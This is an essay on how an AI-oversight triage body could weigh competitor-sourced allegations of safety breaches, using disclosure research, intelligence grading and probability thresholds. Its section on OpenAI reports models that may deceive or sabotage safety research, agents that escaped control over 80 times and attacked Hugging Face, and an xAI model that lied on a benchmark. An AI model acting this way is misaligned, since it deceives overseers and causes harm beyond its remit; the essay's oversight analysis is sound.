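Anonymous reporters get fewer compulsory questions because answers that are harmless individually can identify someone when combined. If 30 people saw B's schedule, learning that the reporter has since left B might reduce the list to three, and learning that the reporter now works for another frontier developer might reduce it to one. Disclosing a lawsuit is riskier, since court records are often public and contain names. The date of a share grant can reveal the day someone started a job. The questions that remain compulsory cover payment, the source of the evidence and contact with other developers. Their answers reveal much less about the reporter's identity and are the most useful for judging whether a rival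 is behind the report.

Some reporters will leave questions blank, and screeners will probably not be suspicious enough when they do. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had pairs of volunteers play a game in which one player saw a number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the first player earned more for a high one. In theory, silence should mean the lowest possible number, because anyone with a higher one would reveal it. But guessers consistently guessed too high when the other player said nothing, even though everyone played 45 rounds and took both roles.

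Players' guesses improved when the researchers revealed the true number after each round or told players how often people had stayed silent at each number. A triage body could tell its screeners how often reporters who skipped the payment question turned out to have been paid.

Suspicion of silence is fair towards a company, which runs little risk by answering. It is much less fair towards an anonymous insider, who may leave a question blank from fear, with nothing to hide. The body should therefore treat refusals differently:

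- If a company refuses a compulsory question, the body reads the complaint for signs of immediate danger, then returns it as incomplete.
- If a confidential reporter refuses, a screener calls to ask why. If the reporter still won't answer, the body treats anything that rests on that person's word as if it came from a rival, and checks the documents as usual.
- An anonymous reporter can tick "I can't answer without identifying myself", and the body still follows up anything it can check.

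Reporters should never lose confidentiality or protection from retaliation because they refuse to disclose conflicts of interest. Otherwise, the disclosure form would again make protection depend partly on their motives.

### When disclosure backfires

Experiments suggest that asking people about conflicts of interest can make the information they give worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known one, which tested what happens when advisers have to disclose a conflict. Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the details. The researchers divided 147 students into advisers, who could examine six jars of coins closely, and estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the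 estimator guessed high. The researchers told some estimators about this conflict and hid it from others.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice (true average $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice above the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

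Disclosure raised the average advice by $4, but the average gap between the advice and the estimate grew by only about $2.50. Estimators who were told of their adviser's conflict were almost exactly right on average, partly by luck, because people tend to undervalue jars of coins and the inflated advice offset this. Their individual estimates were more scattered, so their typical error was larger.

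The researchers suggest that advisers may inflate their advice because they expect the estimator to discount it. Advisers may also feel entitled to exaggerate once they have given a warning, which the researchers call moral licensing.

Cain's second experiment had 261 participants and used four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for between $175,000 and just over $200,000. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Their advice averaged about $204,000 without a conflict, $236,000 with a hidden one and $255,000 with a disclosed one. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later investigated both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). FORRT, which catalogues attempts to repeat published studies, lists one replication of that paper, by Sunita Sah, and rates it successful. Sah again found more biased advice after disclosure, but little or no evidence that disclosure changed how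 recipients made their estimates.

Sah and Feiler (2020), however, list three studies in which disclosure improved advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that experiments with positive results often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose.

For a triage body, the most useful follow-up is Robertson's *Biased Advice* (2010), which repeated the coin task online. Robertson gave participants simulated advice based on the earlier results and measured how far their guesses were from the average private estimate of impartial advisers. With one biased adviser, disclosure and the worse advice that came with it raised the average error from $4.85 to $6.49. When a second, unbiased adviser was available, participants could use the warning, and disclosure reduced the average error from $3.97 to $2.75.

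Robertson also attached a conflict label to sound advice. Participants' average error was $4.77 with that label, $3.56 with a label stating that the adviser earned more for accuracy, and $4.71 when they knew nothing about the adviser's incentives. The conflict label itself therefore did hardly any harm. People were already wary, and being told there was no conflict made them rely on good advice. This is a reason to ask every reporter the questions, because an answer of "no shares, no payments, no job offers" is also useful.

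The findings about advisers apply only partly to accusers. Moral licensing should be weaker in a rival company, which owes the triage body no professional loyalty and so has little guilt to relieve. It may be stronger in an engineer who wants to be fair to former colleagues. The finding on strategic exaggeration applies fully, because a rival that expects the body to discount its claims has an incentive to inflate them. The rival can inflate an opinion or an estimate far more easily than a dated document. Unlike the estimators, a screener can ask B for its records, so the body's position is closer to that of Robertson's participants with two advisers. The body can also penalize exaggeration, whereas the advisers in the coin experiment faced no penalty for it.

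Another problem with disclosure also applies to competitors' allegations, which is that a biased source can still influence people who have been warned about the bias. In an experiment by Cain and Don Moore, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted to push their answer in that direction. The suggested figures pulled answers strongly towards them, and the warnings made no significant difference.

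Cain also describes a mock trial in which an openly interested accuser, the plaintiff's lawyer, suggested damages of either $15 million to $50 million or $50 million to $150 million. The median award was $15 million with the lower range and $50 million with the higher one, although the judge had told jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence.

A's power estimate can still bias a screener who has read A's disclosure form. Before opening the estimate, the screener should write down how much power the data centre would draw if B were only serving customers, and how much if B were training a large model.

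### Short sellers and other interested accusers

Short sellers sell borrowed shares and profit if the price falls before they buy them back. Some publish reports accusing companies of fraud and send their evidence to the SEC. They have an even more direct stake in the accusation than a rival developer would.

The SEC accepts tips from interested outsiders. Better Markets (2025), an American non-profit, reports that the SEC awarded more than $255 million to 47 whistleblowers in fiscal year 2024, and notes that investors and other market observers can qualify as well as insiders. The recipients that the SEC (2020) described included outsiders who had supplied detailed analysis of wrongdoing. But the SEC pays an award only if the information came from the person's own knowledge or analysis and led to a successful case. An interested outsider therefore can't earn an award just by repeating a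 rumour.

The short seller Carson Block received a $14 million SEC whistleblower award in March 2022. Bloomberg Law's *Carson Block Sued Over $14 Million SEC Whistle-Blower Award* (2022) reports that a former researcher, Kevin Barnes, then sued for half of it, claiming to have co-written the report behind the case. Block countersued for defamation. According to Bloomberg Law's *Carson Block Sues Ex-Researcher Over SEC Whistle-Blower Claims* (2022), the 2011 report accused Focus Media, a Chinese company, of financial fraud. Law Street Media's *Whistleblower, or Opportunist?* adds that Block accused Barnes of tipping off a hedge fund before publication and then going to work for it.

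Whoever is right about Barnes, the dispute shows why a form should ask who prepared a report and who has already seen it. The accusation led to an enforcement action, and more than ten years later its two alleged authors still disagreed about who wrote it.

A short seller can make money as soon as a report is public, even if the SEC never acts, but loses money if the market doesn't believe it. A rival that files confidentially, by contrast, gains only if the verification body burdens or halts the accused developer, and loses little if the allegation is wrong. Confidentiality therefore removes much of the profit from a bad accusation, but a rival still needs another reason to be careful, such as a penalty or a reputation with the screeners.

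European antitrust law relies on accusers who compete with the companies they accuse and broke the law alongside them. Under the European Commission's leniency policy, the first member of a cartel to confess and supply sufficient evidence against the others can escape its fine. The recitals of the Whistleblower Directive cite this policy as proof of how much insider reports matter. A leniency applicant has to explain its own part in the cartel and tell the Commission which other authorities it has approached. The Commission wants the applicant's documents and doesn't turn it away for having an interest in the case, but officials can use their knowledge of that interest to decide which parts of its account need more care.

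### Would the questions silence rivals?

One objection to asking reporters about conflicts of interest is that the questions mostly deter honest reporters and do little to expose dishonest ones, since a rival that has paid an insider will tell the insider to tick "no". For example, a safety researcher at a rival company may read a developer's system card and realise that a test which normally takes two weeks can't have been done in two days, which few other outsiders would notice. But the researcher may abandon the report when the form asks about salary, shares and lawyers. Answering may require the employer's permission, and the answers could surface in a lawsuit. Screeners who see the word "competitor" may also stop reading carefully.

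Some rivals will falsely deny a conflict of interest, but without the question they could hide it without lying. A false denial is a specific statement that the body can check against payments and employment records, and it may be easier to disprove than a vague allegation about B. It also makes trouble for other people involved, such as a lawyer who has to certify who is paying the fees.

Discouraging honest researchers is a more serious drawback, though the body can reduce this risk. It should ask everyone the same core questions so that rivals don't feel singled out. The form should ask for the allegation first and the reporter's interests afterwards. The first screener should note which parts of the allegation can be checked before seeing the disclosure answers or who sent it. The page should also say that working for a competitor doesn't disqualify anyone. The OpenAI researcher who criticised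 the release of Grok 4 named his employer without being asked, which suggests that at least some people in his position don't mind the question.

Some researchers will still abandon the form before finishing. The web form can anonymously count how many people stop at each question, and the body should shorten any part where many give up. The objection that disclosure questions deter reporters is weak for companies, because a developer with the staff to estimate a rival's power use can spend an hour explaining what it stands to gain.

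### Developer A's answers

In the hypothetical case, A completes one form for its own complaint, and the engineer completes another for the confidential report. Both forms add a few facts to the case.

| Question | Developer A | The engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Competes with B and employs an engineer who left B in February | B until February, then A |
| Job offers | Offered the engineer a job in January | Accepted A's offer while still at B |
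| Shares | None in B | Shares in A, received on arrival, and none in B |
| Payments | Paid its own analysts and lawyers | Salary from A, which has also offered to pay for a lawyer |
| Legal disputes | None | None, but still owes B a duty of confidence |
| Help with the report | Two analysts, a law firm and the engineer | None with this report |
| Source of the evidence | Satellite images of the cooling equipment and public electricity data | Saw B's schedule at work and kept no copy |
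| Seen by another developer | No developer besides A | A heard the same account in March |
| Evidence left out | The data centre also ran near full power for ten days in December | Doesn't know whether B changed the schedule later |
| Timing | Noticed the rise in power on 8 March and plans a release in May | Saw the schedule in January and reported after the triage body's invitation |

The engineer's shares in A matter less than they first seem to. If the shares are worth $2 million and a halt at B raises A's value by 1%, the engineer gains $20,000 on paper. A screener can learn more from the job offer, because the engineer agreed to join A while still working at B. The screener should ask whether the engineer, after accepting the offer, still attended the meetings where B might have added the test. The engineer should turn down A's offer of a lawyer and use one that the triage body pays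 for.

A's answer about December is the most valuable. If the data centre ran near full power that month without a large training run, heavy use by customers could also explain the March readings. If nobody had asked about December, A's lawyers would probably have left it out of the complaint, and everything in the complaint could still have been true.

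## Grading the source and the content of a report

By the end of March the triage body has Developer A's complaint, the engineer's confidential report and two completed disclosure forms. Its screeners know who would gain from a halt at Developer B. They still have to decide how far to believe the allegation before anyone has questioned B.

California faces a similar problem with reports of AI accidents. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) says that how the state triages incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risks for years. Anti-doping bodies decided how to triage the information they receive some time ago.

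### From information to actionable intelligence

The International Testing Agency treats everything it receives as information at first. Its experts reclassify a report as "anti-doping intelligence" if they judge it relevant, reliable, accurate and usable. They then compare it with the other information they hold, and it becomes "actionable intelligence" when they can decide on a next step. An AI triage body could do the same work in six steps: acknowledge the report, check remit and urgency, grade the source, grade the content, decide, and record why.

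The International Testing Agency normally acknowledges a report in writing within three days if the reporter has left a way to reply. An acknowledgement also records the date, which matters if a rival later claims to have warned earlier than it did.

The screener then checks whether the allegation concerns a commitment that the body oversees. The agency may pass reports outside its field to other sports organisations, the police or public authorities, and it keeps them equally confidential. The screener has to assess urgency before grading the report, because grading takes time. California's SB 53 gives developers 24 hours to tell an authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a triage body should read new reports at least that fast. If a report says a model is currently attacking outside networks, the screener should phone the developer's security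 team at once, whoever sent the report, because the call does little harm if the report is wrong.

The agency first assesses a report's materiality, reliability, veracity and accuracy, and how the reporter got the information. An AI body should not ask for accuracy this early. A screener can't tell from a complaint whether the accused developer skipped a test, but can tell whether some record would settle the question. The first promotion, from information to intelligence, should therefore depend on whether the allegation is relevant and checkable.

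The agency may go back to the reporter with questions before either promotion. If it finds no basis for action, it either archives the report or keeps it in a database for future reference. Keeping weak reports makes sense because a vague report about B in March may mean more when another arrives in June. But an AI body shouldn't archive reports as "malicious", as the agency does, for the same reason that reporters shouldn't lose their confidentiality for acting out of malice.

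Intelligence that passes grading can lead to a targeted drug test, a new analysis of stored samples, an investigation or a referral to another authority. The nearest equivalents in AI are giving B an extra place in the next round of routine record checks and rechecking logs that B has already handed over.

The agency's staff log each investigative and analytical step in the case file. An AI body's log should also contain both grades, the name of the person who gave each one, and where each claim originally came from.

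### The Admiralty scale

Many intelligence services and police forces have graded reports with the Admiralty scale, also called the NATO system, or with a scale derived from it. The World Karate Federation's *Policy for Gathering Anti-Doping Intelligence* sets out the version below. Each report receives a letter for its source and a number for its content, so a report might be graded B3.

| Letter | Source | Number | Content |
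|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubts and a perfect record | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources, logical, consistent with other information |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, right most of the time | 2 | Probably accurate: unconfirmed, but logical and consistent with other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubts, but right in the past | 3 | Possibly accurate: unconfirmed, reasonably logical, agrees with some other information |
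| D | Usually unreliable: significant doubts, but right in the past | 4 | Possibly inaccurate: unconfirmed, possible but not logical, no other information |
| E | Unreliable: a record of invalid information | 5 | Probably inaccurate: unconfirmed, not logical, contradicted by other information |
| F | Unknown: no basis for a judgment | 6 | Unknown: no basis for a judgment |

Doubts about a source may concern its authenticity, trustworthiness or competence. An F for the source or a 6 for the content means that it cannot be judged. These are not the worst grades, although they come last on their scales. A screener who reads F as the worst grade will rank an engineer who has never reported anything before below a known liar.

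A source's grade does not determine the grade of the content. An unreliable (E) source can send a genuine document, and a reliable (A) source can pass on a rumour. If the screener merges the two grades into a single "medium", nobody reading the file can tell these cases apart. The next step for a good document from a poor source is to check it for forgery, while a rumour from a good source needs to be traced to whoever started it.

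Research suggests problems with how people use the scale. Baker, McKendry and Mace reported in 1968 on a US Army field exercise in which most grades were matching pairs such as B2. Good sources tend to send good information, but the pattern also suggests that many officers made one judgment and wrote it down twice. In 1975 Michael Samet asked 37 US Army officers how likely reports with various grades were to be true, and their answers for the same grade varied widely.

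*Meta-informational Cue Inconsistency and Judgment of Information Accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu, 2023) reports two similar experiments with 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts. The further apart the grades for source and content were, the less the analysts agreed with each other, and the less consistent each analyst was when shown the same grades again. Both experiments were small, and they tested how people read grades, not how they assign them. The result is still a problem for competitor-sourced allegations, because a source with an obvious motive and a document that anyone can check would get a low grade for source and a high grade for content, the combination on which the analysts were least consistent.

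The karate federation's chief executive and anti-doping manager grade the source first and the information second, so the first grade may influence the second. A triage body with enough staff should have a different person assign each grade. One would grade the content without knowing who sent it, and the other would grade the source without seeing the content grade. Each should explain their grade in a sentence, because one later reader may take "possibly accurate" to mean 30% and another 60%. Every few months, all the screeners could grade the same ten old reports and compare results.

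### Four reports about Developer B

Suppose two more reports about B arrive in the same week. One comes from a campaign group whose last three allegations about other developers proved wrong. The group encloses what looks like a booking log for B's main computing cluster from 1 January to 15 March, with no slot for the monitoring test. The other comes from a contractor at B whose two previous reports were both right. The contractor has heard from a colleague that B did run the test, failed it and deleted the result.

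| Report | Source | Content | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's estimate of power use | F | 3 | Ask A for its readings from December |
| The engineer's memory of the schedule | F | 2 that B planned no test, 3 that B skipped it | Ask who at B would know |
| The campaign group's log | E | 2 | Check whether the log is genuine |
| The contractor's rumour | B | 6 | Ask who the colleague is and what they saw |

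A and the engineer both get an F because neither has reported before, even though the engineer had inside access to B until February and A never did. The letter grades depend heavily on track record, and most reporters will have none in a field with a handful of frontier developers. The source grader should therefore add a note on what the reporter could have seen. For the engineer, it might read "direct access to B's plans until February, none since".

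The engineer's report needs two numbers because it supports two claims to different degrees. Screeners should grade each claim separately, or a weaker claim will get the same number as a well-supported one in the same document.

The log is a better place to start than the contractor's report, even though the contractor has the better reputation, because someone can begin testing the log right away. The group's poor track record is a reason to check the log carefully for forgery, but if the log passes, the track record no longer matters much.

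The contractor's rumour shows a gap in the scale. The claim is logical but unconfirmed, and the body holds no other information on it. A 2 or a 3 would require some agreement with other information, and a 4 is for claims that are not logical, so the rumour gets a 6. Because the scale gives better grades to claims that agree with what the body already knows, it will tend to undervalue the first report of a breach that nobody suspected. A 6 should therefore never by itself be a reason to close a case.

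A dated test record from B would do much to settle the first three reports, but to settle the fourth, the body would need to know whether anyone had deleted anything.

### How far a report should move a screener

The grades don't convert into a probability. Screeners eventually need at least a rough one, because each possible step against B requires a different level of belief. They can reach one by estimating how often a reporter of this kind would make the allegation if it were true, and how often if it were false.

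Suppose that 100 of 1,000 situations like B's, or 10%, involve a real breach. A rival reports 60% of the real breaches, which gives 60 true reports. It also alleges a breach in 20% of the 900 innocent cases, which gives 180 false reports. Of the 240 reports, 60 are true, so a report from the rival raises the chance of a breach from 10% to 25%.

An insider reports 30% of real breaches but makes allegations in only 2% of innocent cases. With 100 real breaches and 900 innocent cases, that gives 30 true reports and 18 false ones, so the chance that an allegation is true rises to 62.5%. The insider misses more breaches than the rival does, but the insider's allegations are much stronger evidence.

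All these rates are invented. The result depends on the ratio between the two rates and on the starting chance:

| Chance of a breach beforehand | After the rival's report | After the insider's report |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 23% |
| 10% | 25% | 62.5% |
| 30% | 56% | 87% |

The false-alarm rate matters just as much. If the starting chance is 10%, an allegation raises it to 57% when the rival makes false allegations in 5% of innocent cases, but only to 14% when the rival does so in 40%. If a rival complains 60% of the time whatever has happened, the chance stays at 10%, because its reports carry no information. If an insider's false-alarm rate is 10% instead of 2%, the insider's report is no stronger evidence than the original rival's, since the ratio of the true-report rate to the false-alarm rate is the same for both (30 to 10 and 60 to 20).

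A source's silence is also evidence. If the rival reports 60% of real breaches and has said nothing about B, the chance of a breach falls from 10% to about 5%. The insider's silence lowers it only to about 7%, because insiders often don't report breaches. This assumes that the rival could have noticed the breach, and many breaches won't be visible to it.

Hotline substantiation rates can't fill in the missing numbers, because they don't show how many breaches lead to a report. A triage body could check a few developers at random each year, whether or not anyone had accused them, to learn roughly how common breaches are and how many go unreported. With so few developers, the estimates would stay rough for years, and rivals' false-alarm rates could change in the meantime.

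The calculation is still worth doing with guessed numbers, because it makes screeners state their guesses. Two screeners who disagree about A's complaint may find that they agree about A's honesty but disagree about how often developers skip tests.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a second rival, Developer C, also reports that B skipped the test. If C has its own evidence and the same rates as the first rival, both would report 36 of the 100 real breaches (60% of 60%) and make a false allegation in 36 of the 900 innocent cases (20% of 20%). The chance of a breach is then 50%.

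But if C only repeats what it heard from A, it will report whenever A does, whether A is right or wrong. The two reports still come from the same 60 true cases and 180 false ones, so the chance that the allegation is true stays at 25%. A screener who treats C's report as independent doubles that probability to 50% with no new evidence. A third report that also repeats A, counted the same way, would raise it to 75%, and a fourth to 90%.

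Reports can overlap even when neither source copied the other. A and C might separately study satellite images of the same data centre, and both will be wrong if B was only using it to serve customers. The campaign group's log appears to support the engineer's account, but it would look the same if a forger had written it after hearing that account.

A's complaint and the engineer's report are a harder case. A heard the engineer's account in March, and its analysts noticed the rise in power use on 8 March. The electricity data doesn't depend on the engineer's memory, so it is new evidence. But if A examined B's power use only because of what the engineer had said, A was looking for confirmation, and the screener should ask what else A examined.

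To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the verification body should trace every claim to the person or instrument that first observed the fact, and count those original sources instead of the reports. Ten reports that all go back to one engineer are one piece of evidence. A 1 on the Admiralty scale requires confirmation by independent sources, so tracing is also the only safe way to award it. Anonymous reports are harder to trace, so the body should assume that an anonymous report with no new detail has the same origin as an earlier one.

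### When the facts are public and the promise is not clear

The grades and the arithmetic help little when everyone agrees on what happened. The Midas Project, a non-profit that describes itself as a watchdog, has made allegations of this kind against OpenAI under SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The project does not compete with OpenAI, so its allegations are not competitor-sourced, but a rival could have filed the same ones. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the project has also argued that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, may have broken California law.

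The first allegation came in February 2026 and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

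OpenAI had published most of the relevant facts itself. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it conceded that its monitoring of internally used models was retrospective and would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards. It also wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every model rated High needed such safeguards internally. It had meant only High-rated models that could also work independently for long periods, which it calls long-range autonomy.

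OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident of its compliance, and that substitute tests and its own experts had found no long-range autonomy in the model. But it acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for that ability. It also reported there that testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had watched the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. That makes OpenAI's assurance harder to accept without a proper test, though it doesn't prove long-range autonomy.

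Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the Midas Project's findings, that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with Calvin. All three were reading documents that the project had also read, so they add nothing on the facts, and counting them as further reports would be the error just described. Their agreement is still some evidence of what the wording means.

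Nolan reports that the Midas Project also said OpenAI was responsible for clearing up any ambiguity before the launch. This is the group's best point, because a promise doesn't restrain a company much if the company can explain what it meant on the day it appears to break it.

The second allegation followed in September. In May OpenAI had published a separate document to satisfy SB 53. It covers four categories of risk and sets out three tiers for each except harmful manipulation. Loss of control over a model is one of the categories with tiers. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, confirms that the models' system cards do not mention the tiers. OpenAI again replied that it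 was confident of its compliance. It said it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices meet legal requirements. The Midas Project responded that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment for loss of control.

The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly supports each side. OpenAI commits to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It promises to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but not specifically the tier. However, it also says that it currently estimates the probability and severity of loss-of-control risks, and that it reviews a model's risk tiers before accepting the remaining risk.

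A triage body could ask for one document to find out whether OpenAI made that assessment for Astra. If it did, the dispute is about how much OpenAI had to publish. If it did not, OpenAI probably broke its own framework, which is much more serious.

No ruling or fine over either allegation has become public. In February the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. On 16 November the Attorney General sued OpenAI, but over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, perhaps because SB 53 did not cover that attack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the Attorney General's office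 that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A missing loss-of-control assessment would therefore be a safety concern as well as a paperwork failure.

The Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If so, a private triage body without subpoena powers can't count on getting its one document unless developers have agreed to hand it over.

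A screener who receives a report like these should separate the factual claim from the interpretation. The factual claim, that OpenAI published no tiers, can be checked within an hour and rated 1, and it would get the same rating if xAI had sent it. The rest is a question of interpretation, which the Admiralty scale can't grade and which needs a decision rather than an investigation. Gallagher points out that no independent body settles such disputes before a model ships. A small panel of lawyers and engineers could do this and publish each interpretation, which would then bind every developer with similar wording. Developers could also ask the panel what a promise means before a release, without accusing anyone.

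A company has an incentive to read a competitor's promises strictly and its own loosely. The panel should ask any company that complains whether it accepts an equally strict reading of its own promises. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

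## Setting how much corroboration each response requires

Given Developer A's complaint and the invented rates used earlier, there is a 25% chance that Developer B skipped its test. A triage body that acts on complaints like this one will act against an innocent company three times out of four. That can still be the right policy if the body only asks for a list of dates, but not if it announces that B broke its word. Each step therefore needs its own corroboration threshold, which is the support an allegation must have before the body may take that step.

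### A threshold for each step

The earlier formula can set these thresholds, with *F* in place of *C* and *M* in place of *L*. *F* (for a false alarm) is the harm a step does to an innocent developer, and *M* (for a missed breach) is the harm it prevents when the developer is guilty. The body should take the step when the chance of a breach is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

Suppose again that stopping a breach is worth 20 units, whichever step achieves it.

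| Step | Harm to an innocent developer (*F*) | Threshold when *M* is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Private inquiry | 1 | about 5% |
| Inspection | 10 | 33% |
| Public finding of a breach | 80 | 80% |

An inquiry takes a compliance officer a day or two. An inspection pulls engineers away from their work for a week and lets outsiders near trade secrets. A public finding can drive away a company's customers, investors and staff, and a correction a month later won't bring all of them back. At 25%, A's complaint justifies only an inquiry. The engineer's separate report barely changes this, because the engineer's memory was already the main source for the complaint.

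The formula compares each step with doing nothing, which is seldom the alternative to an inspection. Suppose an inquiry alone would prevent half the harm, because some guilty developers would answer falsely. An inspection then prevents only 10 more units of harm than an inquiry and does 9 more to an innocent developer. The threshold for going straight to an inspection is therefore 9/(9 + 10), or about 47%.

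The result depends even more on *M*. If a breach would do 200 units of harm, the inspection threshold drops to about 5% and the public-finding threshold to 29%. A rival could then get B inspected with very little evidence by alleging the worst kind of danger. The body should set *M* for each commitment before any complaint arrives, and shouldn't raise it because a reporter uses alarming language.

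Great danger is a reason to inspect sooner, but not to lower the threshold for a public finding. A finding states that a breach happened, and a body that published findings when the probability of a breach was 29% would be wrong about seven times in ten. The World Anti-Doping Code similarly requires panels to be comfortably satisfied that a violation occurred before they declare one. That standard is higher than a balance of probabilities and lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

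### From a private inquiry to a public finding

Nobody can measure these harms precisely, so the body's written rules should describe kinds of evidence instead of percentages. The time limits below are suggestions.

| Step | Evidence needed | When B learns of it | B's chance to reply | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk check | A claim that some record could settle | Never, if the case ends here | None needed | Everything |
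| Private inquiry | One checkable fact that points to a breach, even if a rival supplied it | When the request arrives | Five working days | The complaint, its author and B's answers |
| Inspection | Support from a source that doesn't depend on the reporter | The day before | During the visit, then ten days to correct a draft | The inspection itself and the reporter's identity |
| Public finding | Evidence that B has been able to contest | When it receives the draft | Three weeks and a hearing | Trade secrets and, unless the reporter agrees, the reporter's identity |

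If the body sends the same inquiry to B and four other developers to protect its source, it should tell all five to keep every scheduling record and test log since 1 January. Otherwise a guilty developer could delete the evidence while it prepares its answer.

Suppose B sends a test record from January, filed under another name. Of the 240 complaints in the earlier example, 60 were true and 180 were false. If 80% of the innocent developers can produce such a record, and 5% of the guilty ones can forge one that passes the body's checks, then 144 innocent and 3 guilty developers will send one. The chance of a breach falls to 2%, below even the threshold for an inquiry, so the body should close the case.

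B might also refuse to answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a regime could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, or presume that it hides a more serious breach, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The milder option suits a private triage body better, because a developer may refuse in order to protect a trade secret.

Now suppose B's answer is inconclusive, and the campaign group's booking log, which shows no slot for the monitoring test, is genuine. Say that half of guilty developers would have such a log (the others booked a slot and never used it), as would the 5% of innocent developers that ran the test on another cluster. The log is then ten times as likely if there was a breach. It would exist in 30 of the 60 true cases and 9 of the 180 false ones, so the probability that the allegation is true would be 30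 out of 39, or 77%.

A 77% probability is enough to justify an inspection but not a public announcement, since a body that published at that level would name an innocent company nearly one time in four. The figure also assumes that the log has nothing to do with A. The engineer left B in February, so they can't have taken a log that runs to 15 March, but A may know someone else at B or may fund the campaign group. The screener should ask about both possibilities before anyone arranges an inspection.

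How inspectors deliver the notice can affect what they find. The World Anti-Doping Agency warns in its standard for 2027 that notifying an athlete by letter alone may reduce the chance of gathering evidence. It recommends that, in suitable cases, someone hand over the letter in person and an investigator explain the benefits of cooperating. Inspectors at B could likewise hand the notice to its head of safety and ask for the test logs at the same meeting. The agency also requires investigators to look for evidence that there is no case to answer. At B, that means searching for the test under other names and on other clusters.

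A compulsory pause in training needs stricter conditions than the formula alone would set. Baker and colleagues would allow a verifier to demand one in extreme cases while it investigates. If a pause is assigned the 10 units used earlier for a halt, the formula would permit it at 33%, the same threshold as for an inspection. But a pause gives A what it stands to gain from a false complaint, before anyone has checked the facts. The body should therefore also require signs of immediate danger, and the pause should end after a few days unless the inspectors have found something.

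### Sealed suits under the False Claims Act

American law hides one kind of accusation from the accused for much longer. Under the False Claims Act, a private person or company that knows of fraud against the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. The accused company's competitors have brought some of these suits. The plaintiff files the complaint under seal and gives the Justice Department a written account of substantially all the material evidence. The defendant does not receive the complaint for at least 60 days, while the government investigates and decides whether to take over the case.

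The seal lets investigators collect evidence before anyone can destroy it, and it protects the defendant from publicity about an unchecked claim. But judges often extend it, sometimes for years. When it ends, the complaint usually becomes public even if the government declines to join the case.

A triage body should copy the initial secrecy, but not the length of the seal or the later publicity. A developer can finish a large training run within 60 days, so the body should decide whether to open an inquiry within about ten working days. If it closes the case, the complaint should stay sealed permanently.

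The party that files a sealed complaint sometimes breaks the seal itself. In *State Farm v. United States ex rel. Rigsby*, a case about insurance claims after Hurricane Katrina, a lawyer for the plaintiffs sent sealed material to journalists. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that such a breach doesn't require a court to dismiss the suit. The same approach would work if A leaked its complaint to embarrass B. The body could punish A for the leak and still pursue the case, since dropping it would let a guilty B escape because of A's misconduct.

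### Thresholds in sport and arms control

From January 2027, anti-doping organisations will have to investigate when they have "reasonable cause" to believe that a breach may have occurred. The World Anti-Doping Agency defines reasonable cause as a credible and justifiable basis, "more than a hunch or speculation, but not conclusive proof". Organisations must also document their decision, whether or not they investigate.

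A's complaint would probably meet that test, since its power estimate and the engineer's memory amount to more than a hunch. But the reasonable cause test doesn't distinguish between evidence that justifies an email and evidence that justifies sending an inspection team. A comment in the standard adds something like a lower threshold, under which organisations should follow up raw information that contains no direct evidence of a violation if doing so could lead to such evidence.

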